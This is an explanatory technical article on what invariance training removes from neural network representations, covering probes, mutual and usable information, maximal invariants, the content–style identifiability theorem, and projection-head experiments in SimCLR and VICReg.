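# What Invariance Training Removes from Neural Network Representations

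## Invariant, absent and unused: three claims about information in a network

Invariance training is a family of methods that train a neural network to respond the same way to inputs that differ only in ways its designers consider irrelevant. For example, a network should recognize a car whatever its color, and give the same diagnosis from a chest X-ray whichever hospital took it. Designers use these methods to help a network cope with new data, to keep an attribute such as gender out of a decision, or to stop a language model from following a hint in a prompt. When the training works, the answers stop changing, but the information about color or hospital may either be gone from the network or still be there without affecting the answer.

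A neural network computes in steps called layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new vector of numbers, called activations. These activations are the network's representation of its input at that layer. The encoder (or backbone) is the part of the network that designers keep after training to provide representations for later tasks. A head on top of the encoder turns the representation into an output, such as a probability for each class.

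### A classifier that should not depend on colour

Suppose that someone wants a classifier of everyday objects whose answers do not depend on colour. The crude way is to convert every image to greyscale first. That would build in exact invariance to greyscaling and to shifts of hue, as *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out, but it is not common practice, because many later tasks need colour. The usual method is augmentation: a random change to an input, such as cropping or recolouring, that training treats as irrelevant. The designer feeds the network two altered copies of each photograph, called views, and penalises any difference between the two resulting vectors. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, a method for learning from unlabelled images, crop and recolour each image twice and use the mean squared distance

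s(Z, Z′) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z′ᵢ‖²

where zᵢ and z′ᵢ are the vectors for the two views of image i, and n is the number of images in the batch. This is an invariance loss. It is zero when both views of every image give the same vector.

It is also zero when every image in the world gives the same vector, a failure that researchers call collapse. Bardes and colleagues therefore add a penalty on any coordinate whose standard deviation across the batch falls below 1, and another on covariance between coordinates. In a classifier that learns from labels, the need to tell the classes apart does the same job. (They compute all of these terms on the output of a projection head, an extra network on top of the encoder that they discard after training, and not on the encoder's own representation.)

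The running example is a network with an encoder h and a head c, which produces the output c(h(x)) for an image x. The target signal is the attribute that the designer wants the network to discard, in this case colour.

### Three claims

"The network ignores colour" can mean at least three things.

*Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi, 2024) defines a model g as invariant to a transformation t if g(t(x)) = g(x) for every input x. Here g may be the whole network or only the part up to some layer. If a layer is invariant to recolouring, so is everything the network computes from that layer alone, but earlier layers may not be invariant even if the output is. Trained networks seldom reach exact equality, so the paper measures sensitivity, which is the average distance between the representations of two images that differ only in the transformation,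 divided by the average distance between the representations of any two images. A sensitivity of 0 is perfect invariance, while a value near 1 for recolouring means that recolouring a photograph moves its representation about as far as replacing it with another photograph.

Colour information is absent from a layer if nobody can predict an image's colour better with the layer's activations than without them. Absence is therefore about a statistical relation across a whole collection of images, whereas invariance is about how the layer responds when someone changes a single image.

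It can also mean that colour information is unused, which is the causal claim that changing whatever in the representation carries colour would not change the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same distinction between information that a decoder could extract from a representation and information that later computations use. Testing whether information is unused requires intervening on the activations. For example, in vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports final-layer activations from which a probe could read the count, although replacing them no longer affected the prediction.

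A toy network with two coordinates shows how disuse and absence come apart. Let the encoder compute h(x) = (s, k), where s scores how car-like the shape is and k is +1 for a red object and −1 for a blue one. The last layer multiplies the first coordinate by one and the second by zero:

y = 1·s + 0·k = s

A red car with s = 2 has the representation (2, +1) and the output 2. Repainting it blue changes the representation to (2, −1) but leaves the output at 2. The output is invariant to colour and colour is unused, but the second coordinate still always shows which colour the car is.

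The toy is an instance of a general construction. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, starts from any encoder h and head c, appends an arbitrary quantity q(x) to the representation, and extends the head so that the new coordinate plays no part:

h_q(x) = (h(x), q(x)),  c_q(u, v) = c(u)

The output is the same for every input, whatever q is. From this, Sevetlidis derives the criterion that a network's input–output behaviour settles a property of its representation only if every admissible pair of encoder and head with that behaviour shares the property. Absence of colour and invariance of an inner layer both fail this criterion, so output tests alone cannot establish either. The evidence has to come from the architecture, the training objective, or measurements on the representation itself.

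Colour information can also be absent from a layer that is not invariant to colour, or present in one that is. Let b be +1 for cars that face left and −1 for cars that face right, with both directions equally common among red and blue cars, and let a layer consist of the single number b·k. Repainting a car flips the sign of this number, so the layer is not invariant. But the number is +1 for half of the red cars and half of the blue cars, so it can't be used on its own to infer colour. In contrast, if shape and colour are correlated because most red vehicles in the collection are fire engines, a perfectly invariant layer that detects fire engines still provides good evidence about whether a vehicle is red.

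### Reading an attribute with a probe

The standard test for absence is a probe, a classifier trained on frozen representations. To test for colour, a researcher runs labelled images through the trained encoder, records the activations at one layer, trains the probe to predict colour from them, and scores it on held-out images. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because probes take measurements without changing the network's weights.

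A probe's accuracy can only be interpreted against a baseline. With ten equally common colours, random guessing is right 10% of the time, and if one colour is more common than the rest, always guessing that colour does better. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) collected pictures of 708 kinds of object, each with one typical colour out of ten. White was the most frequent, with 99 kinds, so the majority baseline is 99/708, or 13.98%. They tested the probes only on kinds of object missing from the probes' training data. On the 86-million-parameter version of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, accuracy at the best layer was 77.0% for full-colour images and 48.6% for greyscale ones. When they also evened out the brightness of each greyscale image, accuracy was 43.8%, still about three times the baseline.

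Those greyscale inputs contain no hue. The probe picked up the colour that such objects usually have. Chen and colleagues checked this with artificially recoloured objects (a blue strawberry, say). After greyscaling, probes could not recover the artificial colour but could still recover the typical one. "Colour" thus covers two attributes, the hue of the pixels and the usual colour of the object, and anyone claiming that colour is absent has to specify which they mean.

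The choice of probe matters as much as the baseline. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the coordinates. Suppose a layer holds both b and b·k from the example of the cars. Their product is k, so together they determine the colour, but the best logistic regression on the two coordinates gives each colour a probability of 50% for every car. A small nonlinear network can learn to multiply the coordinates and recover the colour perfectly.

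Nonlinear probes raise the opposite worry, that the probe may have learned the task itself and its score may reflect little about the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same at every occurrence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the nonlinear probe's selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

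Such controls can reverse a conclusion. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a study of language models, describes six cases in which a two-layer probe scored high on the real labels and just as high on shuffled ones. Without the control, the activations would have seemed to reveal the colour of objects. Low selectivity means that one cannot tell whether the probe relied on spurious features, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, but it does not prove that the attribute is missing. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, considers control tasks well suited to properties of single words but finds it less clear how to build them for whole sentences.

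A probe that is too powerful can undermine a claim that colour is present, while one that is too weak or badly trained can undermine a claim that it is absent. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) gives an example of the second problem. After one attempt at removing an attribute, small neural networks could predict it only at chance level, while a support vector machine, another type of nonlinear classifier, reached about 80%. Once the researchers had re-expressed the same representation in fewer dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The information had been there throughout, but in a form that made the networks hard to train.

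### Total information and usable information

Information theory offers a definition of absence that does not depend on any probe. Write C for the colour of a random image and Z for its activations at some layer. The mutual information

I(C; Z) = H(C) − H(C | Z)

is the uncertainty about the colour, in bits, minus the uncertainty that remains once one has seen the activations. It is zero exactly when C and Z are statistically independent. In the two-coordinate toy network, with red and blue equally common, it is one bit, the most it could be.

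Mutual information obeys the data processing inequality. If a network computes layer Z₂ from layer Z₁ alone, then I(C; Z₂) ≤ I(C; Z₁), so a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one. Probe scores nonetheless often rise with depth. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that a linear probe for the object class was wrong 99% of the time at the input and 31% of the time at the last block of layers. The network had made the information about the class easier for a linear classifier to extract without increasing the amount of it.

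In language models, the total amount of information about the prompt may hardly vary. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformer language models with random starting weights, any two different prompts produce different activations at the last position with probability one. It also proves that training by gradient descent preserves this property. The researchers tested six models and found no two prompts with the same activations in billions of comparisons. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, and coarse rounding can make different activations identical. Where the theorem holds, a predictor with unlimited computing power could recover the whole prompt from one vector, including any cue that training was supposed to remove. Measured by mutual information, nothing in the prompt is then absent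 from the vector, and training can change only how easily the information can be read.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a measure for that. They fix a family V of predictors, for instance all linear ones, and define

I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | Z)

Here H_V(C | Z) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve when predicting the colour from the activations, and H_V(C) is the lowest without them. If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For the layer that holds b and b·k, the usable information about colour is zero bits for logistic regression and one bit for a family of predictors that can multiply the two values.

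Xu and colleagues use encryption as an illustration. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text, but a reader who cannot decrypt it learns almost nothing from it. Decryption creates usable information, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully states that the inequality still holds, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. In practice, then, a claim that information is absent means that no predictor in a given class can use it, and the claim is stronger when the class is wider.

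### The argument, premise by premise

The attractive conclusion about the colour classifier is that its encoder has lost all information about colour and nothing else. This conclusion requires six premises, though not every method needs all of them.

1. Training reaches invariance. Speicher and colleagues give the reasoning: since the transformations are random, networks "have to become invariant to them in order to minimize their loss". Garrido, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Leveraging World Models in Visual Representation Learning*, add a condition, that the network receives no description of the transformation. Without one, their predictor scored 0.00 on a test of whether it could reproduce a transformation's effect, where 1 is perfect; with one, it scored 0.82.

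2. What the trained layer lacks, earlier layers lack. The loss acts on one layer, and the conclusion concerns the whole encoder. The data processing inequality does not supply this step, because it limits later layers by earlier ones and not the other way round. The support would have to come from training, which adjusts all the layers together to reduce a single loss.

3. Only the target is lost. If the encoder learns to represent what the two views share, as Garrido and colleagues describe it, then shape and texture should survive recolouring untouched. The premise does allow for costs on tasks that need the target itself. In *Planckian Jitter* (2022), leaving out colour augmentation improved accuracy on a flower-recognition test by 12.75%, since colour helps to identify flowers.

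4. The transformations cover every carrier of the signal. Recolouring alters hue. Brightness patterns and the identity of the object can also carry information about colour, and an augmentation that leaves them alone gives the network no reason to discard them.

5. What the adversary cannot read, nothing can. Some methods replace the augmentations with an adversary, a classifier that learns to predict the target signal while the encoder learns to defeat it. *TabChange* (2026), which applies the technique to tables of data, states the expected result directly: the encoder learns to remove the attribute's information from the representation.

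6. What is not used is not there. Anyone who infers removal from unchanged answers depends on this premise, and the toy network shows that logic alone does not guarantee it. There is a theoretical case for it all the same. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) proves that if a change to the input leaves the probabilities of the labels as they were, an optimal encoder, one that makes the best possible trade between compression and prediction, gives the same code before and after the change. How much that says about networks short of the optimum is less clear. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every solution of a two-layer linear network that reaches the minimum training error. Most of these solutions leave the hidden layer free to carry input directions that are irrelevant to the task, with the output weights cancelling their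 effect. The solutions with the smallest total squared weights carry none of them.

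## What perfect invariance removes and what correlation preserves

Suppose training succeeds completely, so that an encoder gives exactly the same vector for every recoloured version of an image. The choice of transformations then determines what information the vector can contain, whatever the network's architecture.

### Orbits and maximal invariants

The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the chosen transformations can produce. If the transformations are rotations of a plane around the origin, the orbit of a point is the circle through that point centered at the origin. An invariant function has a single value on each orbit, so we can learn at most which orbit an input lies in from that value.

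A maximal invariant is a function M that reaches this limit. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, define it by the condition

M(x) = M(x⁺) if and only if x ~ x⁺

where x ~ x⁺ means that the two inputs lie in the same orbit. For rotations of the plane, the distance from the origin is a maximal invariant. A constant function is invariant to rotation too, but it is not maximal, because it also merges points on different circles. Any invariant function g is some function of M, as Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, point out, so one can compute g(x) from M(x) without seeing x.

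For an input X with countably many possible values, the total information splits into two parts:

H(X) = H(M(X)) + H(X | M(X))

The first term is the information about which orbit the input lies in, and the second is the information about where in the orbit it lies. An exactly invariant encoder loses all of the second term and may keep all of the first. Dubois and colleagues proved that H(M(X)) is also the minimum number of bits needed to compress X so that the compressed version serves every invariant prediction task as well as the original does. One of their examples is a series of fair coin flips whose order does not matter. A hundred flips contain 100 bits, but the number of heads, which is a maximal invariant under reordering, contains only about 4.4 bits.

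### Twelve hues on a wheel

If each image shows a single object whose hue is equally likely to fall into any of 12 bins around a colour wheel, independently of its shape, the hue carries log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits. Suppose the augmentation shifts the hue by a random number of bins, from 0 to 11. The orbit of an image is then the same object in all 12 hues, so an exactly invariant encoder loses all 3.58 bits but can keep everything about the shape.

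An object with two coloured parts, such as a strawberry and its leaf, has 144 possible combinations of hues, or 7.17 bits. Turning the wheel shifts both parts by the same amount, so each orbit holds 12 combinations and there are 12 orbits, one for each possible difference between the two hues. The encoder still loses 3.58 bits, but it can keep the other 3.58. Someone could tell from its vector that the leaf is four bins away from the strawberry, but not that the strawberry is red.

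In practice, designers often shift the hue only slightly. Suppose the shift is −1, 0 or +1 bin, with probability 1/3 each. An exactly invariant encoder must give bins 0 and 1 the same vector, and also bins 1 and 2, and so on around the wheel. All 12 hues therefore get the same vector, and the encoder again loses all 3.58 bits, even though no single shift turns a red object green.

An encoder that is allowed a small error can keep coarse information about hue. For example, it can record one bit that is 0 for bins 0 to 5 and 1 for bins 6 to 11. For eight of the 12 hues, every shifted version has the same bit. The other four hues lie next to a boundary, and one shift in three changes their bit, so two independent views disagree with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Over all hues, the views disagree in 4/12 × 4/9 = 4/27 of cases. They agree in the other 23/27, so training that merely penalises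 disagreement may well preserve the bit.

Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, turned this into a general theory. They consider a random walk that goes from one view to an image that could have produced it, then to another view of that image, and so on. They look for functions f that satisfy

E[f(next view) | current view] = λ f(current view)

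with λ between 0 and 1. If one scales f so that its mean square is 1, the mean squared difference between its values on two views of the same image is 2 − 2λ. A function with λ = 1 is exactly invariant, and one with λ near 1 changes slowly along the walk.

On the hue wheel with one-bin shifts, only a constant function of hue has λ = 1. The cosine and sine of the hue angle have λ = ((1 + 2 cos 30°)/3)² ≈ 0.83, which gives a mean squared difference of 0.34 between two views of an image, compared with 2 between unrelated images. For the cosine of twice the angle, λ is 0.44. Johnson and colleagues proved that when a representation has a fixed number of dimensions, the functions with the largest λ are the best choice in the worst case for predicting labels that are roughly the same across views. Whether coarse hue survives therefore depends on whether any dimensions are left after the functions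 with larger λ. On two synthetic tasks, they approximately extracted these functions from trained networks, with an accuracy that varied with the strength of the augmentation and the form of the model.

We can also measure how much a single shifted view still reveals about hue. Dubois and colleagues show that for random augmentations, the required number of bits becomes I(X; A(X)), the information that the augmented copy A(X) carries about the original X. Turning the wheel at random leaves zero bits about hue. The one-bin shift leaves log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits of the original 3.58. In their experiments with handwritten digits, a compressor needed 185.3, 79.0 and 5.7 bits per image under three increasingly destructive sets of augmentations. Recording only the digit would take at least 3.3 bits.

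Those compressors were penalized for every bit they kept. Most invariance training includes no such penalty. For example, when Dubois and colleagues added a compression step to the finished representation of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with their captions, the number of bits fell sixfold on average with no effect on predictions. CLIP had kept information that the tasks did not need because its training did not explicitly penalize keeping it.

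Cropping makes the problem of small steps worse. A close crop of clear sky could come from thousands of photographs, and an exactly invariant encoder would have to give them all the same vector. Wu, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations*, call such shared views collisions and argue that augmentation works because of them. In their tests, flipping and greyscale conversion, which they class as collision-free, did about as well as no augmentation, and cropping accounted for most of the benefit. They expect the best results when shared views connect the images into a network that is not too dense. But if chains of shared crops connect every photograph to every other, an exactly invariant encoder would give them all the same vector, which would hold no information about any particular photograph. A useful encoder trained on such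 crops can therefore be only approximately invariant.

### The content and style model

Real images do not come in bins. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, instead describe each image by a vector of continuous hidden variables, z = (c, s). The content c is whatever the augmentation never changes, and the style s is whatever it may change. A rendering function f turns the variables into an image. The two views are

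x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃)

where s̃ differs from s in a random subset of the style variables. Content and style need not be independent. Content may even cause style, as when the kind of fruit determines its colour.

The theorem needs three technical assumptions. First, the rendering function is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so an image determines its hidden variables exactly. Second, the hidden variables have a smooth probability density that is positive almost everywhere. Third, every style variable has a positive chance of changing, and when it changes, its new value can fall anywhere in some neighbourhood of the old one. The designer must also know n_c, the number of content variables, because the encoder g has exactly that many outputs, each between 0 and 1.

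The encoder minimises

L(g) = E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is the invariance loss from the previous section. The second rewards high entropy, which means spreading the outputs as evenly as possible over the available space, and this rules out collapse. In practice the researchers approximated this objective with a contrastive loss, which pulls two views of one image together and pushes different images apart. Theorem 4.4 of the paper states that for every smooth encoder g that minimises L, g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h, so the output contains all of the content and depends on nothing else.

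The proof begins by constructing an encoder that inverts the rendering function to recover c, then rescales c so that its values fill the unit cube uniformly. Its outputs for the two views agree exactly and have maximum entropy, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. Any other minimiser must therefore also achieve exact agreement and a uniform output.

If such a minimiser depended on a style variable at some point, its output would steadily rise or fall as that variable moved across a small interval, because the encoder is smooth. The augmentation has a positive probability of moving the variable within that interval, which would give the two views different outputs and contradict exact agreement. The output therefore depends only on the content c. By an earlier result, a smooth map from one well-behaved density to another must be invertible. This applies to the map from c to the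 output, which takes the density of c to the uniform density, so the encoder gives different outputs for different values of the content.

In terms of orbits, the content is a maximal invariant, and the entropy term pushes the encoder to keep all of it. The theorem's third assumption requires only changes within a neighbourhood, so, as with the hue wheel, even a slight jitter can erase a style variable completely if the encoder reaches the exact minimum.

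### Style that content gives away

von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style variables, which a random three-layer network mixed together. They trained an encoder with five outputs and then tried to predict the original variables from those outputs by nonlinear regression. The score is R², the share of a variable's variance that the regression explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

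| Relations among the hidden variables | Chance that each style variable changes | R² for content | R² for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 100% | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| All independent | 75% | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Dependence within content and within style | 75% | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| The same, and content also causes style | 75% | 0.99 | 0.80 |

An R² of 0.80 for information that the encoder has provably discarded looks like a refutation, but it fits the theorem. If the output is h(c), anyone who can read it can undo h, recover c, and predict style from content. In terms of mutual information,

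I(S; h(C)) = I(S; C)

so the output reveals exactly as much about style as content does. The distributions in the paper's appendix allow a rough check. Content contributes an average variance of 25 to each style variable and random noise contributes 5, so perfect knowledge of content should give an R² of about 25/30 = 0.83. The encoder's 0.80 is close to that.

Content and style are still independent in the third row, so the 0.37 there needs a different explanation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute it to spare capacity. Because correlated content variables partly repeat one another, three outputs were almost enough to capture all five, and the remaining outputs could raise the entropy by encoding some style. An ideal encoder would not show this leakage, whereas the 0.80 mostly reflects style information that even an ideal encoder would reveal.

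To quantify this with the fire engine example from the previous section, suppose that a collection contains equal numbers of fire engines and police cars. 90% of the fire engines are red and the rest blue, while 90% of the police cars are blue and the rest red. Augmentation randomly changes the vehicles' colors, and the encoder learns to record only the class. A probe that predicts "red" for every fire engine and "blue" for every police car still gets the hue right 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The vector contains 0.53 bits of information about hue, out of a possible 1 bit.

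The right baseline for this probe is a guesser who knows the class. That guesser also scores 90%, so the representation adds nothing about hue beyond the class. Alternatively, a researcher can repaint the whole collection at random before training the probe, which lowers its accuracy to 50%. A probe trained on the original images would label a blue fire engine red. These checks don't help a designer who wants hue to be unreadable in the original collection. Augmentation can't remove the remaining 0.53 bits, and removing them another way would mean discarding information about the class, which would hurt any task that needs it.

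### Rendered objects with known factors

Von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a collection of computer-rendered scenes, to study ordinary image augmentations. Each scene shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot, a hare or a dragon, under a coloured spotlight against a coloured background. They know every factor that determines each image. They sampled the background's hue and the spotlight's hue and position independently, but made the object's hue, position and rotation depend on which object it is.

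They produced the second view either by applying an ordinary augmentation to the pixels or by rendering the scene again with new values for chosen factors. The encoder had eight outputs. The table gives accuracy for object class, where chance is 0.14, and R² for the other factors.

| What differs between the views | Class | Object position | Object rotation | Object hue | Spotlight hue | Background hue |
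|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hues, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Turning the image | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Object rotation, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
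| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Colour distortion removed nearly all information about the three hues but kept much about position. Cropping removed information about position and rotation but kept the hue of the background. Rotating the image by a multiple of 90 degrees removed information about the object's position as well as its rotation, which shows how hard it is to make a pixel-level augmentation affect only one factor.

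The second row is the most relevant to correlation. When the researchers changed all three hues directly, the R² for the spotlight and background hues fell to zero, but the R² for the object's hue stayed at 0.30 because that hue depends on the object's class, which the encoder recorded perfectly. Based on the settings in the paper's appendix, knowing the class alone would give an R² of about 0.3 for the object's hue and about 0.28 for its rotation. The latter matches the R² that remained when the researchers changed rotation directly. Under colour distortion alone, the R² for object hue dropped to 0.10, but the encoder had by then also lost much of the class information that helps predict hue.

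None of the augmentations changes what the object is, so class should count as content, yet classification accuracy was at chance with small crops alone. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that the network took a shortcut. Two crops of one scene share a background hue, and matching that hue may be enough to tell which crops belong together. They could reliably recover the class only when they combined crops with colour distortion, which removes the shortcut. Invariance training therefore removed more than its target here, including a factor that the augmentations never changed.

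The pattern was broadly similar when Barlow Twins, which does not contrast different images, replaced the contrastive loss. It also appeared in more than a million real photographs of objects moved by a robot arm. In those photographs, the R² for background colour was 0.09 with colour distortion and 1.00 with crops. Object colour was harder to remove, with an R² of 0.39 under colour distortion.

### How well the assumptions hold

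The theorem's hardest requirement to meet is that the number of content variables be known. The survey *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) lists this as a condition of the result. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave the encoder too few outputs in the artificial experiment, it learned a mixture of some of the content. When they gave it too many, the extra outputs encoded style, because encoding style raises the entropy. The number of outputs mattered less on the rendered scenes. Nobody knows the right number for ordinary photographs, and any surplus outputs can encode the signal the designer wanted to discard.

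The rendering function is assumed to be exactly invertible and noise-free. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested methods that rely on such assumptions on a real apparatus, a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarizers, a camera and several sensors. They set the three colour levels and the two polarizer angles, and an ordinary supervised network could read all five from the images. A method that extends the content and style approach to several views predicted content better than style every time, but it failed to separate the two polarizer angles, even when one view contained a sensor reading that tracked one angle almost perfectly.

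Noise may be part of the problem. A second method in the same study, which learns from deliberate changes to single factors, scored 0.89 out of 1 for recovering the factors on images from a noiseless simulator but 0.29 on real images. Gamella and colleagues caution that only failures in the tunnel are informative, because a method that succeeds there could still fail elsewhere.

Augmentations also violate the model's assumptions by producing images that no setting of the hidden variables could have produced. For example, hue in Causal3DIdent has one degree of freedom, but colour distortion typically varies colour in three. *Position* (2025), which argues for grounding this kind of theory in experiments, describes some common models of the hidden variables as too simple to account for heavy crops.

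The guarantee also requires infinite data and a perfect minimum. When von Kügelgen and colleagues changed only the hues, the object's position along one axis should have survived as content, but the representation predicted it with an R² of 0.15. They think this probably happened because the contrastive loss compares each image with a limited number of others. If the encoder can tell those images apart without using the position, keeping it does little to lower the loss.

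Recent extensions relax some of these conditions. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) shows how to recover both content and style from several sources of data without assuming that the hidden variables are statistically independent, as long as the styles differ enough between sources. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) instead assumes that shared variables (content) and private variables (style) are independent. Under that assumption, content carries no information about style, so isolating content would also make style unreadable. If content and style are correlated, style can still be partly predicted from content, even with a stronger guarantee that content has been isolated.

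*Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) addresses another limit of the theorem, which identifies content only as a block, without separating its individual factors. One encoder might store an object's horizontal and vertical position, and another their sum and difference, and neither would lose information. Smith's method lets the factors fluctuate around a fixed average for each image and records the strength of the augmentation. If each factor's variance responds differently to that strength, the method can tell the factors apart, up to their order, scale and offset. In Smith's experiments, this worked almost perfectly on synthetic data and improved the separation of factors in simple drawings of shapes.

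Von Kügelgen and colleagues classify any attribute that changes between views, even slightly, as style, which the ideal encoder erases. Smith instead treats the average value of a slightly jittered attribute as content and trains the encoder to keep it.

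## Where in the network the information is lost

The theorem on content and style applies to an encoder whose own output minimises the loss. Designers of image networks usually apply the loss to the output of a projection head, then discard the head and keep the encoder. The theorem therefore implies that the encoder has lost the target signal only if we also accept the second premise from the first section, that any information missing from the layer trained to be invariant is also missing from earlier layers.

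### How contrastive training works

The projection head became standard with SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled photographs that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) proposed in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*.

1. Draw a batch of N photographs (4,096 by default).
2. Make two views of each photograph by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and sometimes blurring it. This gives 2N views.
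3. Run every view through the encoder, a ResNet-50, which produces a vector h of 2,048 numbers.
4. Run h through the projection head g, a small network with one hidden layer, which produces a shorter vector z = g(h), by default of 128 numbers.
5. Compute the loss from the z vectors and adjust the weights of both the encoder and the head to reduce it.

For a view i whose partner from the same photograph is j, the loss is

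ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how sharply the loss depends on differences in similarity. The sum runs over the other 2N − 1 views in the batch, so the loss is that of a classifier picking view i's partner from among them.

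With 4,096 photographs there are 8,191 candidates. If all of them are equally similar to view i, the loss is log 8,191, or about 9.0. If τ is 0.1 and every wrong candidate has similarity 0, a partner with similarity 1 gives a loss of 0.32, and a partner with similarity 0.9 gives 0.70. The loss therefore falls as the views agree more closely, but no term forces them to be identical.

When training ends, the designer discards g and uses h for later tasks.

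### The same network before and after the head

Chen and colleagues suspected that the head was removing information, since its output has to be the same for differently transformed views. To check, they trained small nonlinear probes to predict which transformation an image had undergone, once from h and once from g(h). They made both vectors 2,048 numbers long, so that size could not explain a difference in accuracy. For three of the four tests, they also added a new transformation to the training augmentations: rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees, random noise, or a Sobel filter, which keeps mostly an image's edges.

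| What the probe predicts | Chance | Accuracy from h | Accuracy from g(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or corrupted with noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or Sobel-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The rotation row is a counterexample to the second premise. The probe did barely better than guessing on the output of the head, a small network, but was right about two thirds of the time on its input. Testing only the head's output, where the loss is applied, would have led to the wrong conclusion that the network had discarded rotation.

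The first row shows that even the layer the loss is applied to can fail to become invariant. Chance is 80% because the augmentation turns one view in five grey, but the probe reached 97.4% from g(h). This may be because the loss depends on distances, whereas a probe needs only a consistent difference. Suppose that turning an image grey moves its unit-length vector by 0.1, always in the same direction. The cosine similarity between the grey and coloured views is then 0.995, which barely raises the loss, but a probe can detect the change perfectly if nothing else varies in that direction. This does not explain why the head removed rotation so much more thoroughly than greyscale.

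In *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations*, Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023) found a similar drop on three-dimensional objects. They rendered more than 52,000 objects 50 times each, each time randomizing the object's rotation, the light's position, and the hues of the floor and light. Two renderings of the same object served as the two views. A nonlinear probe then predicted the rotation between two renderings from their vectors, and a linear probe predicted the hues.

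For comparison, they also trained networks on two altered copies of a single rendering, so both views showed the object in the same pose and lighting. This does not train the networks to ignore changes in pose.

| Method | Views | R² for rotation, encoder | R² for rotation, after head | R² for hue, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Two renderings | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| SimCLR | One rendering, altered twice | 0.54 | not reported | 0.83 |
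| VICReg | Two renderings | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| VICReg | One rendering, altered twice | 0.56 | not reported | 0.25 |

R² for rotation fell from 0.50 before the head to 0.23 after it with SimCLR, and from 0.41 to 0.23 with VICReg. The remaining 0.23 reflects information about rotation that passed through the head. It cannot come from a correlation between rotation and the kind of object, because the rotations were random for every object.

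Longer training made little difference. Between 500 and 2,000 passes through the data, R² for rotation fell from 0.44 to 0.41 in VICReg's encoder and rose from 0.46 to 0.50 in SimCLR's.

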